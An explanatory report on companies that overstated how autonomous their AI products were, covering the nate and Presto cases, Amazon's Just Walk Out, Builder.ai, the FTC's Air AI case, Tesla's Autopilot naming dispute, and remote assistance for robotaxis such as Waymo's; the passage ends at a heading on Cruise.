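During checks before the first funding round, an employee of a venture capital fund asked for nate's current failure rate "in terms of when a human needs to get involved". According to the SEC, Saniger replied in February 2020 that the success rate was 93% to 97%, looking at "the automation piece only" and assuming that nate's users were representative of the entire world. He put it above 99% for the shoppers and sites nate was targeting.

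The reply gives a success rate, excludes some reasons for failure, such as a declined card, and describes an imaginary set of customers. It does not give the number of last month's orders that a person had completed. An order that a contractor in the Philippines typed in correctly would count as a success, and the SEC alleges that people were completing virtually all orders at the time. If an investor had asked how many orders there were and how many no person had touched, it would have been much harder to give an answer like this, though a determined liar could have invented those numbers too.

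Saniger also arranged for an employee of the fund to buy something through the app. The purchase went through, and the employee believed that the technology worked. The SEC alleges that Saniger required engineers to stand by during demonstrations to make sure that test purchases succeeded. It also alleges that he gave engineers a "VIP" list of potential investors' email addresses so that workers could promptly complete any orders those people placed later.

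The list matters because it would have defeated the obvious precaution of trying the app again at home, without the founder watching. Saniger allegedly told another fund that the average order took 10 seconds to process, but The Information reported in June 2022 that nate sometimes placed orders hours after the customer pressed the button. An investor might have caught the delay by buying something cheap through an account nate could not connect with the fund and noting when the retailer's confirmation arrived. Several such purchases at odd hours would have been a better test. A fast result would have proved little, since a contractor might have been free.

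### Why most of nate's own staff could not have told a reporter

Prosecutors allege that Saniger told employees to keep the automation rate secret and restricted access to the dashboard that displayed it, falsely claiming that the data was a trade secret. The SEC also alleges that he told the automation engineers not to report on the AI's progress to other employees. If so, a reporter could have interviewed a dozen honest people from nate's marketing and design teams and heard from all of them that it was an AI company.

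Two people with direct knowledge of nate's practices told The Information that workers in the Philippines had manually entered customers' data for a significant portion of nate's transactions in 2021. Someone with direct knowledge of the fundraising said that nate had not disclosed this to at least some of the investors it approached.

The press reported that humans handled "a significant portion" of transactions, while the government later claimed they handled nearly all of them. The two claims are compatible, and they probably differ because of the evidence each could obtain. Two well-placed sources can establish that a company keeps many typists busy, but showing that the software did almost nothing requires the company's own counts.

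The SEC's wording also varies. For the 2021 funding round, it alleges in one paragraph that few if any purchases went through without manual processing, and in another that most required manual processing. Any of these versions would contradict a pitch document that described nate as able to "transact online without human intervention", but a court may have to decide how false the claims were.

After that round nate did automate some of its work. From the autumn of 2021, according to both sets of allegations, it used bots, scripts that follow fixed steps on particular websites. Saniger had told investors that such bots crashed whenever a shop changed its pages. When a bot completed a purchase without human help, that purchase was autonomous, even if the software was crude. By 2022, therefore, a claim that nate used no people would still have been false, but a claim that it automated a good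 share of its orders might have been true. Counting human interventions could not settle whether its claim about neural networks was true.

The SEC alleges that nate failed to complete its next funding round after the article was published. Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, says Saniger allegedly responded that nate used people only for payment risk, labelling data, training, and completing purchases in certain "edge cases". That would be a reasonable defence if the edge cases were rare, but outsiders could not see how many there were. Gehan, also writing for The Information, later reported, citing three people directly familiar with the matter, that the app had stopped processing payments and that nate had cut most of its workforce. The company dissolved in January 2023.

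MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025) reported the plea in December 2025, along with a $250,000 bond that allows Saniger to live in Spain. According to Quinn Emanuel, as of June 2026, pretrial motions in the criminal case were due in September and a status conference was set for 5 November. The SEC's civil case had moved more slowly because the agency had to serve Saniger in Spain. Neither case appears to have reached a verdict. Quinn Emanuel describes the matter as the first of its kind to head for trial instead of settlement, so a jury may hear the engineers and contractors cross-examined, which never happened with Presto.

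### Amazon's shops and the opposite error

By 2024 readers were used to stories of supposed AI that turned out to be people working abroad, and some were ready to believe another on thin evidence. Amazon's Just Walk Out system lets shoppers take goods from the shelves and leave without stopping at a till. Cameras and weight sensors detect when someone handles a product, software works out who took what, and the shopper is sent a receipt. In April 2024 Amazon announced that it was removing the system from the larger US grocery shops that used it.

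Gizmodo then reported that more than 1,000 people in India had been watching and labelling videos to ensure accurate checkouts. Pixel Envy's *Amazon's 'Just Walk Out' Technology Is an Illusion* quotes Gizmodo as adding that the cashiers "were simply moved off-site". This implied that the workers were handling every sale in real time, as cashiers do.

The story came from The Information, which had published the facts almost a year earlier and now complained that others were distorting them. It had reported that, as of mid-2022, more than 1,000 people in India had jobs that included labelling images and video to train the system and double-checking some transactions. Amazon disputed the number of staff but acknowledged both kinds of work.

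These jobs have very different implications for autonomy. Labelling last week's video to improve the software does not change last week's receipts. If the workers in India had done only that, Just Walk Out would have been fully autonomous in the shop. But a worker who reviews an unclear clip and decides whether the shopper took the yoghurt, before Amazon charges for it, is doing part of the cashier's job.

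Amazon (2024) replied that its staff label and annotate shopping data, and "don't watch live video of shoppers to generate receipts". This denial covers only live video. A worker could still decide what goes on the bill by watching a recording ten minutes after the shopper left. It matters more whether the receipt has to wait for the worker's answer than whether the video is live.

Dilip Kumar, an Amazon vice-president who helped invent the system, was more forthcoming in an interview with Del Rey (2024), *Amazon's co-inventor of 'Just Walk Out' tech*. He said the software assigns a confidence level to each judgment about who took what, and a person may need to verify any judgment that falls below a threshold. Staff also review a sample of the cases close to the threshold, partly because the system cannot audit itself. Kumar said that the vast majority of receipts went out automatically and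 that people reviewed a very small percentage of the videos as part of producing receipts, but he declined to give the exact percentage.

An Amazon executive had an incentive to play down the human role, so the admission that people checked some receipts first is credible. The same incentive makes the executive's claim that the share was very small less credible, and no figure supports it.

The most damaging claim was that people had reviewed about 700 of every 1,000 sales in 2022, a figure Amazon called inaccurate. Kumar told Del Rey that the number sounded high, but agreed that staff had annotated a significant portion of early transactions in the large shops to build the algorithms. Kumar said they had not done this while receipts were being generated.

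Even if 700 is exactly right, the software could have produced anywhere from 300 of the receipts to all of them alone. It produced all of them alone if the reviews were only for training and came after the receipts, and 300 if all 700 reviews came first and the receipts depended on them. Presto's rate left out people who were doing the task, and this one may have included people who weren't, so to interpret either rate, a reader needed to know what the workers did and when.

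Amazon's removal of Just Walk Out from its grocery shops was also poor evidence that the technology had been a sham, though many took it as an admission that it was. Kumar gave ordinary commercial reasons for the decision. He said that people on a big weekly shop wanted to see a running total, and that smart trolleys cost less because the expense of Just Walk Out grows with the floor area it covers. Amazon was at the time selling the system to more small shops in airports and stadiums, and about 140 had it by then. None of this shows how many receipts people checked.

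### Builder.ai and the 700 engineers

Builder.ai, a London company backed by Microsoft, sold custom apps and promoted an AI assistant called Natasha. After the company became insolvent in May 2025, social media posts claimed that Natasha was really 700 engineers in India pretending to be an AI, and news sites around the world repeated the story.

Gergely Orosz, a software engineer who writes the newsletter *The Pragmatic Engineer*, spoke to former Builder.ai engineers and in June 2025 rejected the claim that the company's engineers impersonated a chatbot. The former engineers described real AI tools, including a code generator built on commercial language models, alongside a large number of human developers who worked on customers' apps. The company did employ many engineers, but the story was wrong about their job.

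The impersonation would also have been hard to carry out. Nate's contractors could take an hour over a form because the shopper had already put the phone away. People posing as a code-writing system would have to write long, correct passages within a minute or so, at any time of day, while the customer watched. This makes the popular version of the story unlikely, though it doesn't rule out human help.

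Builder.ai may still have exaggerated. In 2019, when the company was called Engineer.ai, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that it had overstated how much of its app-building was automated, citing current and former staff who had seen the work. The 2025 story was more specific, but an honest software firm could have had the same headcount.

### Which evidence carried each case

The public learned the truth about Presto from the company's own filings. These were strong evidence because they hurt the company, but Presto wrote them only after learning of the SEC's investigation, and needed three attempts. The SEC's order does not state what first prompted the inquiry. The internal messages, unlike the filings, showed that executives had understood the problem while the company was still publishing the rate.

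The first evidence about nate came from people who knew the operation, and documents followed almost three years later. The Information had few sources, but they were close to the work and described a specific process in a specific country. If the allegations hold up, the Slack message and the dashboard will be the strongest evidence, because they recorded the automation rate at the time, before anyone had a stake in a lawsuit.

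Product tests were the least effective way to expose the hidden workers. Presto's customers tested its system with every order and noticed nothing, and nate's investor became more confident after a test purchase. Both tests checked whether the order was right, which the workers were there to ensure.

Job advertisements seem to have played no part in exposing either company, although Presto hired and trained its agents and nate allegedly used hundreds of contractors. An advertisement for drive-through order-takers in Manila would have been an easy and useful lead because it names the task. One for video annotators in India would have been consistent with both Amazon's account of Just Walk Out and Gizmodo's, unless it also specified whether a customer's receipt was held until the annotator had answered.

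## What must a regulator prove to show that an autonomy claim is false?

A regulator can win a case about autonomy without measuring how often people did the work, although the SEC's order against Presto does give the share of customer orders that people entered. What the regulator must prove depends mostly on whom the company was addressing. In the US, securities law covers statements to investors, and consumer law covers advertisements to buyers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the main federal consumer law, which protects small businesses as well as individuals.

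| Charge | What the regulator must show about the claim | What it must show about the company |
|---|---|---|
| Securities fraud | False or misleading on a point material to investors | Intent or recklessness |
| Raising money through a misleading statement | False or misleading on a point material to investors | Negligence |
| Deceptive advertising | Likely to mislead reasonable buyers on a material point | Nothing about intent |
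| Unsubstantiated advertising | The advertisement made the claim, openly or by implication | No reasonable basis for the claim when the advertisement ran |

### Statements to investors

A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably think it important when deciding whether to buy or sell. If a company tells investors how much labour its product saves, the amount of human work behind the product will usually be material. A literally correct statement can still mislead, as when a company publishes an automation rate without explaining that it excludes off-site staff.

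The US Supreme Court held in *Aaron v. SEC* (1980) that the SEC needs to prove only negligence when it charges someone with raising money through misleading statements. The SEC used that charge against Presto, so it did not have to prove that anyone intended to deceive investors. Prosecutors in the nate case, however, must prove the founder's intent beyond reasonable doubt because the charge is criminal fraud.

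Even in a negligence case, the SEC must show that the claim was false or misleading, and for an automation rate that normally means finding out what the staff did. The SEC can demand internal records, but shareholders who sue for fraud usually can't until a judge has refused to dismiss the case. To get that far, they must set out facts that support a strong inference of intent or recklessness, so in effect they need some inside evidence before they can ask for more. Shareholders have still filed several suits over AI claims in 2026, according to *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later*, a law firm's review of enforcement (Fleischaker, 2026).

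### Evidence the advertiser must already hold

Under the FTC Act, an advertiser needs a reasonable basis for a factual claim before publishing it. The amount of evidence required depends on the product, the harm a false claim could do and the cost of testing, among other things. If an ad says that tests support the claim, the advertiser must have those tests.

Suppose a company advertises that its phone agent handles 90% of calls with no human involved, and a rival suspects the true figure is 20%. The rival would need call logs and staffing records to prove this. The FTC can instead ask the company what evidence it had when the advertisement ran. If the company had none, or had tried the agent only on easy calls, the advertisement broke the law whatever the true figure was. The company has to produce its evidence, although the FTC must still persuade a judge that the evidence was inadequate.

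This standard suits outsiders better than securities law because the lack of evidence that usually stops them from proving a case is itself the violation. But the true rate may stay unknown. It might even be 90%, so a reporter who wrote that the FTC had proved the agent needed human help would be overstating the finding.

The FTC took this approach in 2024 with DoNotPay, which sold what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". The agency alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether its chatbot's work matched a human lawyer's, which it could do without grading thousands of legal documents. Skadden's *The FTC Enters New Chapter In Its Approach To Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes how the FTC in 2025 ordered Workado, which sold software for detecting AI-written text, to provide evidence for the accuracy it advertised.

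Members of the public can complain to the FTC but cannot sue under the FTC Act. Companies can challenge a competitor's advertisement before the National Advertising Division, an industry body. Its decisions are not legally binding, but Fleischaker notes that regulators and plaintiffs' lawyers refer to them. Problems it has repeatedly found in AI advertising include demonstrations that imply performance the product can't consistently deliver, and productivity figures based on users' impressions instead of measurements.

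### Air AI and the replacement salesperson

Air AI, a company in Phoenix, Arizona, sold business coaching and a "conversational AI" that made and answered phone calls. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgments, and Other Relief*, filed on 25 August 2025, quotes the company's marketing claims that the software could hold calls of 10 to 40 minutes, act autonomously across more than 5,000 applications and "do the entire job of a full time agent" without training or management. Licences to use and resell the software cost between $25,000 and $100,000.

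According to the complaint, some customers never got the software Air AI had promised them. Others found that it often could not place outbound calls, schedule appointments or take down an email address. They also had to write an answer in advance for every question a caller might ask.

One licence-holder spent months building a test agent for a construction company. It only had to answer questions about a few floor plans and book follow-up meetings. The agent read out parts of the script that were not meant for the caller, hung up on people moments after they answered, and struggled to transcribe basic details. When a question fell outside the script, it made up an answer. The licence-holder decided not to show it to the company.

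Presto had hidden staff working on its orders, but the FTC did not allege that Air AI had any on its calls. Air AI's customers did the extra work, by deciding before each call what the agent should say. The answers the agent invented made it useless, though they were arguably the most autonomous thing it did, since no person had chosen them.

The evidence therefore mainly concerns performance and doesn't include the share of calls the agent completed alone. The FTC didn't need that figure, because Air AI had promised that its agent could do an entire job, and repeated failure at basic parts of the job contradicts that promise. If the company had said that its agent could handle 40% of routine booking calls, a few customers' bad experiences would have been much weaker evidence against the claim.

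Any buyer could have gathered this evidence without seeing Air AI's code or logs, but buyers gathered it after paying. The FTC put their losses at roughly $19 million. Much of the case concerned other promises, about earnings and refunds.

The defendants settled. The FTC's *Unopposed Motion to Enter Into Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction* (2026), dated 24 March, attached an order that all of them had signed. The order includes a judgment of $18 million, but the FTC agreed to suspend all but $50,000 because the defendants could not pay. It also bans them from selling business opportunities and from misrepresenting any goods or services. Such an order takes legal force when the judge signs it.

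The earnings and refund claims also made it easier for the FTC to seek money. If a company has broken only the FTC Act and refuses to settle, the agency must win a final administrative order and then bring a second case in federal court to get money, as DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026) explains. Air AI's sales methods also came under separate rules on telemarketing and business opportunities, which let the agency ask a court for money directly. The FTC would find it harder to get money from a firm that exaggerated only its software's autonomy in an ordinary web advertisement.

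### Tesla and "Full Self-Driving Capability"

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) licenses carmakers and dealers and can suspend their licences over misleading advertising. In complaints dated 28 July 2022, it accused Tesla of making statements that were "untrue or misleading, and not based on facts", according to KSL's *California regulator claims Tesla falsely advertised Autopilot, Full Self-Driving*. In later announcements, the DMV dated the accusations to November 2023, presumably because it had amended them.

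The DMV objected to the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", and to a sentence on Tesla's website describing a system designed to make short and long trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat".

To win, the DMV had to show what Tesla's wording led buyers to believe and that this belief was false. The second part was easy because California's definition of an autonomous vehicle excludes cars that need a driver to monitor them, and Tesla itself told drivers that they had to supervise.

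Tesla argued in 2023 that the DMV had known about the names since 2014 and 2016 and had implicitly approved them by not acting, and that the case violated its right to free speech, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla's response to the DMV's false-advertising allegations* (2023). At a hearing in June 2024, its lawyers pointed to the many notices telling drivers to supervise and said "capability" described what the cars would do after future software updates, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Must Face Autopilot False Ad Claims by California DMV* (2024). The judge, Juliet Cox, let the case go ahead.

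The argument about "capability" has some merit, since people do use the word for potential. It fits the sentence about trips less well, because that sentence says what the system "is designed" to do and mentions no update. The notices helped Tesla even less. In them, Tesla conceded that the cars were not autonomous, and the DMV had already argued that a disclaimer elsewhere on the site contradicted the original claim and "does not cure the violation" (The Washington Times, 2022).

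After five days of hearings in July 2025, the judge found that the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" were misleading and broke state law, and proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days each. On 16 December, the California DMV adopted that finding but reduced the penalty (*DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). It put the manufacturing suspension permanently on hold and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of the name "Autopilot" or have its dealer licence suspended for 30 days. Tesla had already renamed the other product "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

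California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (17 February 2026) reports that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and would keep its licences. This finding concerns only Tesla's wording, and a driver with the software installed would have noticed no difference on the road.

The DMV's announcements cite no intervention rate, and a low one would not have given Tesla a defense. If drivers had to take over only once every 10,000 miles, they would still have to watch the road the whole time, because they couldn't know when they would be needed. A buyer who believed the car didn't need a person to monitor it would therefore still be wrong.

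In a complaint dated 13 February 2026, Tesla sued to overturn the ruling. According to EVMagz, an electric-vehicle site, Tesla argues that the DMV never proved that consumers believed the cars could drive without supervision. Under federal advertising law, the test is generally whether a claim is likely to mislead, and the FTC can often establish the claim's meaning from the advertisement itself. If California's courts required proof of what consumers believed, regulators would need surveys or testimony from buyers. Outsiders such as universities could run those surveys without access to Tesla's data.

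A regulator that only wants a company to change its advertising doesn't have to trace who read it, but buyers who sue as a group for their own losses may have to show that all of them were exposed to the claim. Thousands of Californians bought Teslas after the company claimed on its website that every car sold since October 2016 had the hardware for full self-driving. In October 2026 a federal appeals court threw out an order that had let them sue as a group, because they could not show that they had all been exposed to that claim. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026) notes that the court did not decide whether the claim was false. The drivers have asked the full court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class*.

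### Rules on "robotaxi" and "self-driving"

A regulator can avoid arguments about what buyers believed by banning particular words. Since 2023, a California statute has barred carmakers and dealers from naming a driver-assistance feature in a way that would make a reasonable person think the car was autonomous. The statute does not specify what a taxi company may call a service that uses cars with such a feature.

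The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses taxi services of this kind, took up driver assistance in rulemaking R.25-08-013, announced on 28 August 2025 (CPUC, 2025). In January 2026 it asked companies what limits, if any, it should put on terms such as "robotaxi" and "self-driving". Waymo (2026) replied that Level 2 services, in which a driver must supervise constantly, should not use either term or "driverless". It also wanted a notice before each trip telling passengers that the driver must monitor the car. Waymo competes with Tesla and would gain from such a rule.

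Uber also asked for rules on how companies market Level 2 services. Tesla disagreed, saying its passengers already receive an alert that their ride will use a Level 2 system. In a filing dated 13 February 2026, the same date as its complaint against the DMV, Tesla argued that it should be free to use "driverless", "self-driving" and "Robotaxi", according to EVXL's *Tesla's California "Robotaxi" Is a Limo Service, State Regulator Confirms* (2026).

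A rule like Waymo's would make a company choose between calling its cars Level 2, to avoid the duties of a driverless operator, and advertising a robotaxi and accepting those duties. An outsider could check compliance by comparing a screenshot of the advertisement with the company's statement to the regulator. The rule would still depend on the company declaring its level honestly, and marketing departments would soon look for terms the rule didn't list.

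Commissioner Matthew Baker issued a proposed decision on 4 September 2026. It has no legal effect unless the commission votes for it, and CPUC (2026) said the earliest possible vote was on 8 October. *加州机场放开自动驾驶接送，第一次坐要注意啥？* (驾驶美学, 2026) reports that the commission voted unanimously on 3 December for a resolution on autonomous taxis at airports. The article is labelled as AI-generated and describes no rule on names, so it is poor evidence of whether the commission has settled the question.

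China acted faster. A Xiaomi car crashed shortly after its driver-assistance system had been in control, killing three people. A few weeks later, in April 2025, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology summoned dozens of industry representatives. According to a meeting transcript seen by Reuters, the ministry told them not to use "autonomous driving" or "smart driving" in advertisements for driver assistance.

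### How often the FTC acts, and the case for restraint

The law firm DLA Piper counted 13 AI-washing cases filed by the FTC from the start of 2024 to May 2026, only one more than it had counted by August 2025. Fleischaker writes that the FTC started more than a dozen in 2025 alone, but DLA Piper had counted only four for that year by late August. Fleischaker's figure probably covers the whole period since 2024.

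Few of the cases concern autonomy. Seven of the first 12 involved coaching or business opportunities. DLA Piper's *FTC's latest AI-washing case* (2025) suggests that Air AI may have been the first consumer case about AI agents or about replacing employees, though the case over DoNotPay's robot lawyer was arguably the first about replacing employees. In the thirteenth case, marketing firms allegedly claimed to sell an AI tool that listened to people's conversations through their devices, but had no such tool and were reselling email lists.

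The FTC has also withdrawn an order against an AI company. In 2024 it accused Rytr, which made an AI writing assistant, of giving users the means to produce fake customer reviews, and Rytr settled that December. On 22 December 2025 the agency set aside the resulting order on its own initiative, which the law firm Skadden says it had done only once or twice in two decades. The FTC said that the original complaint had failed to describe a violation and that the order "unduly burdens" AI innovation. The White House had told the agency in July 2025 to look for such orders.

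The FTC argued in Rytr that almost any tool has illegal uses, and that banning one because someone might commit fraud with it would punish honest developers. That is a good reason for caution about restricting what products can do, but it gives little protection to a company that lies about its own product. In the same order, the agency said it would keep pursuing firms that deceive consumers about what their AI can do. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told Congress in April 2026 that such cases help the AI market grow because deception undermines innovation.

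A better argument for restraint in autonomy cases is that an honest company could choose one of the competing scales and a regulator could later reject it. Tesla's complaint about years of official silence has some merit for the same reason. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, warned in the class action that overbroad suits raise costs for companies and consumers.

However, buyers usually can't check autonomy claims themselves, and the DMV argues that false claims about cars endanger lives. Requiring companies to substantiate their claims seems a fair compromise, because a company can protect itself by stating what it measured and keeping the results. A regulator could then let the company choose its own definition of autonomy, as long as the advertisement made that definition clear.

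### What a settlement establishes

Presto settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings, so no judge or jury tested the evidence, but readers can weigh the quoted internal messages themselves. The FTC's complaint against Air AI is weaker evidence because it consists of allegations, and the case settled before the FTC had to prove them at trial.

A settlement establishes what the company must do afterward and shows that the agency thought the case worth bringing. The size of the payment is a poor measure of the strength of the evidence. Air AI's operators are paying only $50,000 because they ran out of money, and a richer firm might pay far more to settle a weak case.

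The Tesla decision is firmer because Tesla contested the case and a judge heard evidence for five days. The company's lawsuit could still overturn it. Even if the decision stands, it establishes only that two product names misled people about the need for a driver, not how often drivers had to step in.

Settlements can also be reversed, so they are unreliable proof that a company broke the law. Rytr's settlement with the FTC lasted about a year, after which the agency no longer thought the company had broken the law.

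## How much do driverless taxis depend on remote staff?

None of the seven developers of driverless vehicles that Senator Edward Markey questioned in February 2026 would say how often remote staff help their vehicles. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, answered that the frequency "varies" (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). Waymo also kept its rate secret, but it has published enough about its staff, and about problems one evening in San Francisco, for outsiders to set limits on the rate. They can rule out remote staff driving the cars all day, but not a car getting advice every few miles.

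### How a Waymo car asks for help

A Waymo car sends a request when its software meets something ambiguous. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of roadworks where the cones stand in an unusual pattern and the car has to find out which lane they close. The process has five steps:

1. The car sends a question, and Waymo's system passes it to a free agent who holds a certificate for that kind of request.
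2. The agent looks at live video from the car's exterior cameras and a 3D picture of what the car has detected. The agent can also rewind the video.
3. The agent replies. The reply may be a yes or no, or a fact such as a lane closure. The agent can also ask the car to use a particular lane or, in the most complex cases, propose a path.
4. The car, which has kept control of its own movement throughout, checks the reply against its latest sensor data and uses or rejects it.
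5. The agent goes back to a pool and takes the next request, usually from a different car.

According to Waymo's letter to Markey, remote staff answer a car's request in "a matter of seconds" on average, and the software resolves the vast majority of requests before anyone answers. A car may also send a request when it could have proceeded confidently without help. Some requests are unrelated to driving, such as checking whether the car is clean or empty. The total number of requests would therefore overstate how much the cars depend on remote staff. A count of the answers that changed a car's plan would be more useful, and Markey asked for that as well.

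Waymo programs its cars to reject unsafe paths suggested by remote agents. In one of the company's videos, a car delays taking a suggested route because a cyclist is about to enter it. If a car stops and can't get going again, a roadside crew collects it. Remote agents don't help avoid collisions, which happen too fast for them to intervene, but they deal with the aftermath. When a Waymo hit a student pedestrian in Santa Monica, an agent in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents.

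Waymo has also built a tool that comes much closer to remote driving. If a car has stopped in the lane beside the shoulder of a fast road, a specially trained agent in the US can make it creep forward at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles, until it is out of the traffic. A person who did this would be deciding when and where the car moved, which is hard to call advice. Waymo said in February 2026 that nobody had ever used the tool outside training. (Tesla lets its remote staff drive at up to 10 mph.)

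Most of this account comes from Waymo. The best outside check is a 2025 audit by TÜV SÜD, a certification company, whose staff spent several days at a remote-assistance centre. Waymo says the auditors examined whether the agents' work counted as assistance or remote driving, and found that it followed the industry's own guidelines. The audit is decent evidence about the kind of help agents give but, as Waymo describes it, did not cover how often they give it.

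### When the advice decides what the car does

Waymo tells its critics that its agents advise the cars but do not drive them. Its head of operations rejects even a comparison with flight dispatchers, because a dispatcher follows a flight from start to finish, while a Waymo agent deals with a car only when the car sends a request. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Koopman replies that the company has remote drivers "in a very real sense", but accepts that they are not full teleoperators.

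On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote agent in Novi, Michigan. The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, which is illegal in Texas. There was no crash, and five other vehicles also passed the bus during the same stop.

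The software had correctly stopped the car, and a remote agent then gave it a wrong answer. Koopman's description seems to fit this case better because the agent made the decision that mattered, although Waymo could fairly say that the car controlled its own steering and brakes throughout. The case also shows that the car has limited ability to reject bad advice. Its software can check a suggested path against a cyclist it has detected, but it has much less information for checking the answer to a question it could not settle by itself.

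It seems unlikely that the agent lacked a US driving licence or had seen an outdated picture, two possibilities that Markey's office raised. The agent was in Michigan, while the Waymo staff with foreign licences work in the Philippines. The stop arms were still out when the car moved off, so a delay of a fraction of a second would hardly have mattered. The NTSB's findings are preliminary, and it has not yet determined the probable cause.

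Video from the bus's cameras could show only a car that waited and then drove on, so anyone watching would naturally have blamed the software. The NTSB presumably got the text of the question and the agent's location from Waymo's records, which it could access because Waymo is a party to its investigation. Austin's school district had reported other Waymos passing its buses since the start of the school year, and in December 2025 Waymo notified regulators of a recall to update the software on 3,067 cars. An outsider with only the videos couldn't tell which of the incidents in Austin began with a person's mistake.

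### What seven companies told Senator Markey

On 3 February 2026, Markey sent letters with 14 questions each to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. Topics included how often remote staff help the vehicles, where the staff work, their qualifications, and cybersecurity. At a Senate hearing the next day, Waymo's chief safety officer revealed that some of the company's agents work in the Philippines. About half of Waymo's agents work there, and none of the other six companies has remote staff abroad.

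The companies were more open about latency, the time a signal takes to travel between the vehicle and the remote worker. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey collected these figures from their letters and from follow-up questions:

| Company | Usual one-way delay (milliseconds) | Worst case (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 | 500 |
| Waymo, US centres | 150 | Not reported |
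| Waymo, Philippines | 250 | Not reported |
| Nuro | 200 | Not reported |
| Motional | 300 from vehicle to agent, 80 back | Not reported |
| Zoox | Not reported | 333 |
| Aurora and Tesla | Not reported | Not reported |

Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. Nobody has established a dangerous delay for remote advice. A Waymo agent needs seconds to look at the scene and reply, so an extra tenth of a second between, for example, Manila and California adds little to the total. Latency matters much more if a person is steering. It doesn't show how often the vehicles need help, which reveals more about their dependence on remote staff.

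The companies gave various reasons for not disclosing how often their vehicles request remote help. May Mobility wrote that the industry has no standard way of counting requests, so its figures would not be comparable with other companies' and could mislead. Nuro cited security, privacy and confidentiality, and Tesla cited trade secrets. Waymo argued that the figure would reveal its engineering progress and expansion plans to rivals. It also said that the raw number of requests was "not material" to understanding how well its software performs.

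May Mobility's objection is reasonable, as Presto's automation rate showed, but a company can address it by publishing its definition next to its number. Waymo's commercial concern is also plausible, since a rival could use the rate to estimate its labour costs. But outsiders can learn little about autonomy from the refusals. Because all seven companies refused, a refusal doesn't help distinguish a company whose cars send one help request a day from one whose cars send one every mile.

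The companies could have said how often their vehicles need remote help, because they already keep records of it. Waymo tracks its requests by city and time of day, May Mobility keeps a database of interactions, and Aurora records every session. A regulator that wanted the rate would only have to decide what to count and ask for these records.

Motional came closest to giving a figure. It wrote that about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 concerned unusual stationary obstacles, and that the share is now about 6%. Motional presents this as progress, and it may well be, but the share could also have fallen because other requests multiplied. For example, if the cars once made 100 requests a week, 90 of them about obstacles, and now make 1,500, the same 90 requests would be 6%.

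The replies also differ on whether staff monitor cars that haven't requested help. Waymo says its agents do not, while Zoox says its staff monitor the fleet but are not "in the loop" until a car sends a request. A count of requests would not include Zoox's monitoring.

On 31 March Markey published the findings and asked the road-safety agency, NHTSA, to investigate. His letter is milder than the publicity around it. Markey (2026) accepts that remote operators are "not inherently unsafe" and may be an important backup. His main objection is that the companies call their vehicles fully autonomous while hiding how much help the vehicles get.

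### What 70 agents could be doing

On 17 February 2026, Waymo published a post arguing that its remote agents act as advisers. It reported that about 70 of them were on duty worldwide at any given time, for a fleet of 3,000 cars that drove over four million miles a week.

If each agent deals with one car at a time, 70 agents can attend to at most 2.3% of the 3,000 cars at once. Even if half the cars are charging or parked, the share of those on the road stays below 5%. So remote staff are not continuously driving Waymo's taxis. The figure of 70 comes from Waymo itself, but driving 1,500 cars at once would take 1,500 people, more than 20 times as many, and the company would struggle to hide them.

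Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* described the 70 agents as "overseeing" the 3,000 cars. On Waymo's account they do no such thing. But they could still be giving a great deal of advice:

- Seventy agents on duty around the clock provide 70 × 168 hours, or about 42 million seconds, of work a week.
- Spread over four million miles, that comes to about 10.6 seconds of an agent's time for every mile.
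- If a request takes 30 seconds, and the agents are always busy, they can answer one about every 2.8 miles.

The 30 seconds is an assumption, because Waymo has said only that an interaction typically lasts seconds. The agents also can't be busy all the time, because a company that wants quick replies has to keep some of them free for the next request. The table shows how much the result depends on how long interactions last and how much of the time agents are busy.

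| Time per request (assumed) | Agents always busy | Busy a quarter of the time | Busy a tenth of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | One per 0.9 miles | One per 3.8 miles | One per 9 miles |
| 30 seconds | One per 2.8 miles | One per 11 miles | One per 28 miles |
| 60 seconds | One per 5.7 miles | One per 23 miles | One per 57 miles |

The figures in the second column are upper limits on the help the agents could give, and the true rate is probably well below them. The 70 also include the emergency team, which spends time talking to police and arranging tow trucks. Still, having one agent for every 43 cars doesn't establish that the cars rarely need a person. At the upper limit of one request per 2.8 miles, agents would answer about 3.5 requests for every passenger trip, counting the miles the cars drive empty.

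The ratio has probably changed since February. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reported on 30 November that Waymo was recalling all 4,488 of its cars, about 50% more than it had when it gave the staffing figure. Waymo told Markey that requests per mile were falling. If it published new headcount and mileage figures, outsiders could recalculate the ceiling, and a large drop would support that claim without Waymo revealing the rate itself.

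### Cruise in 2023

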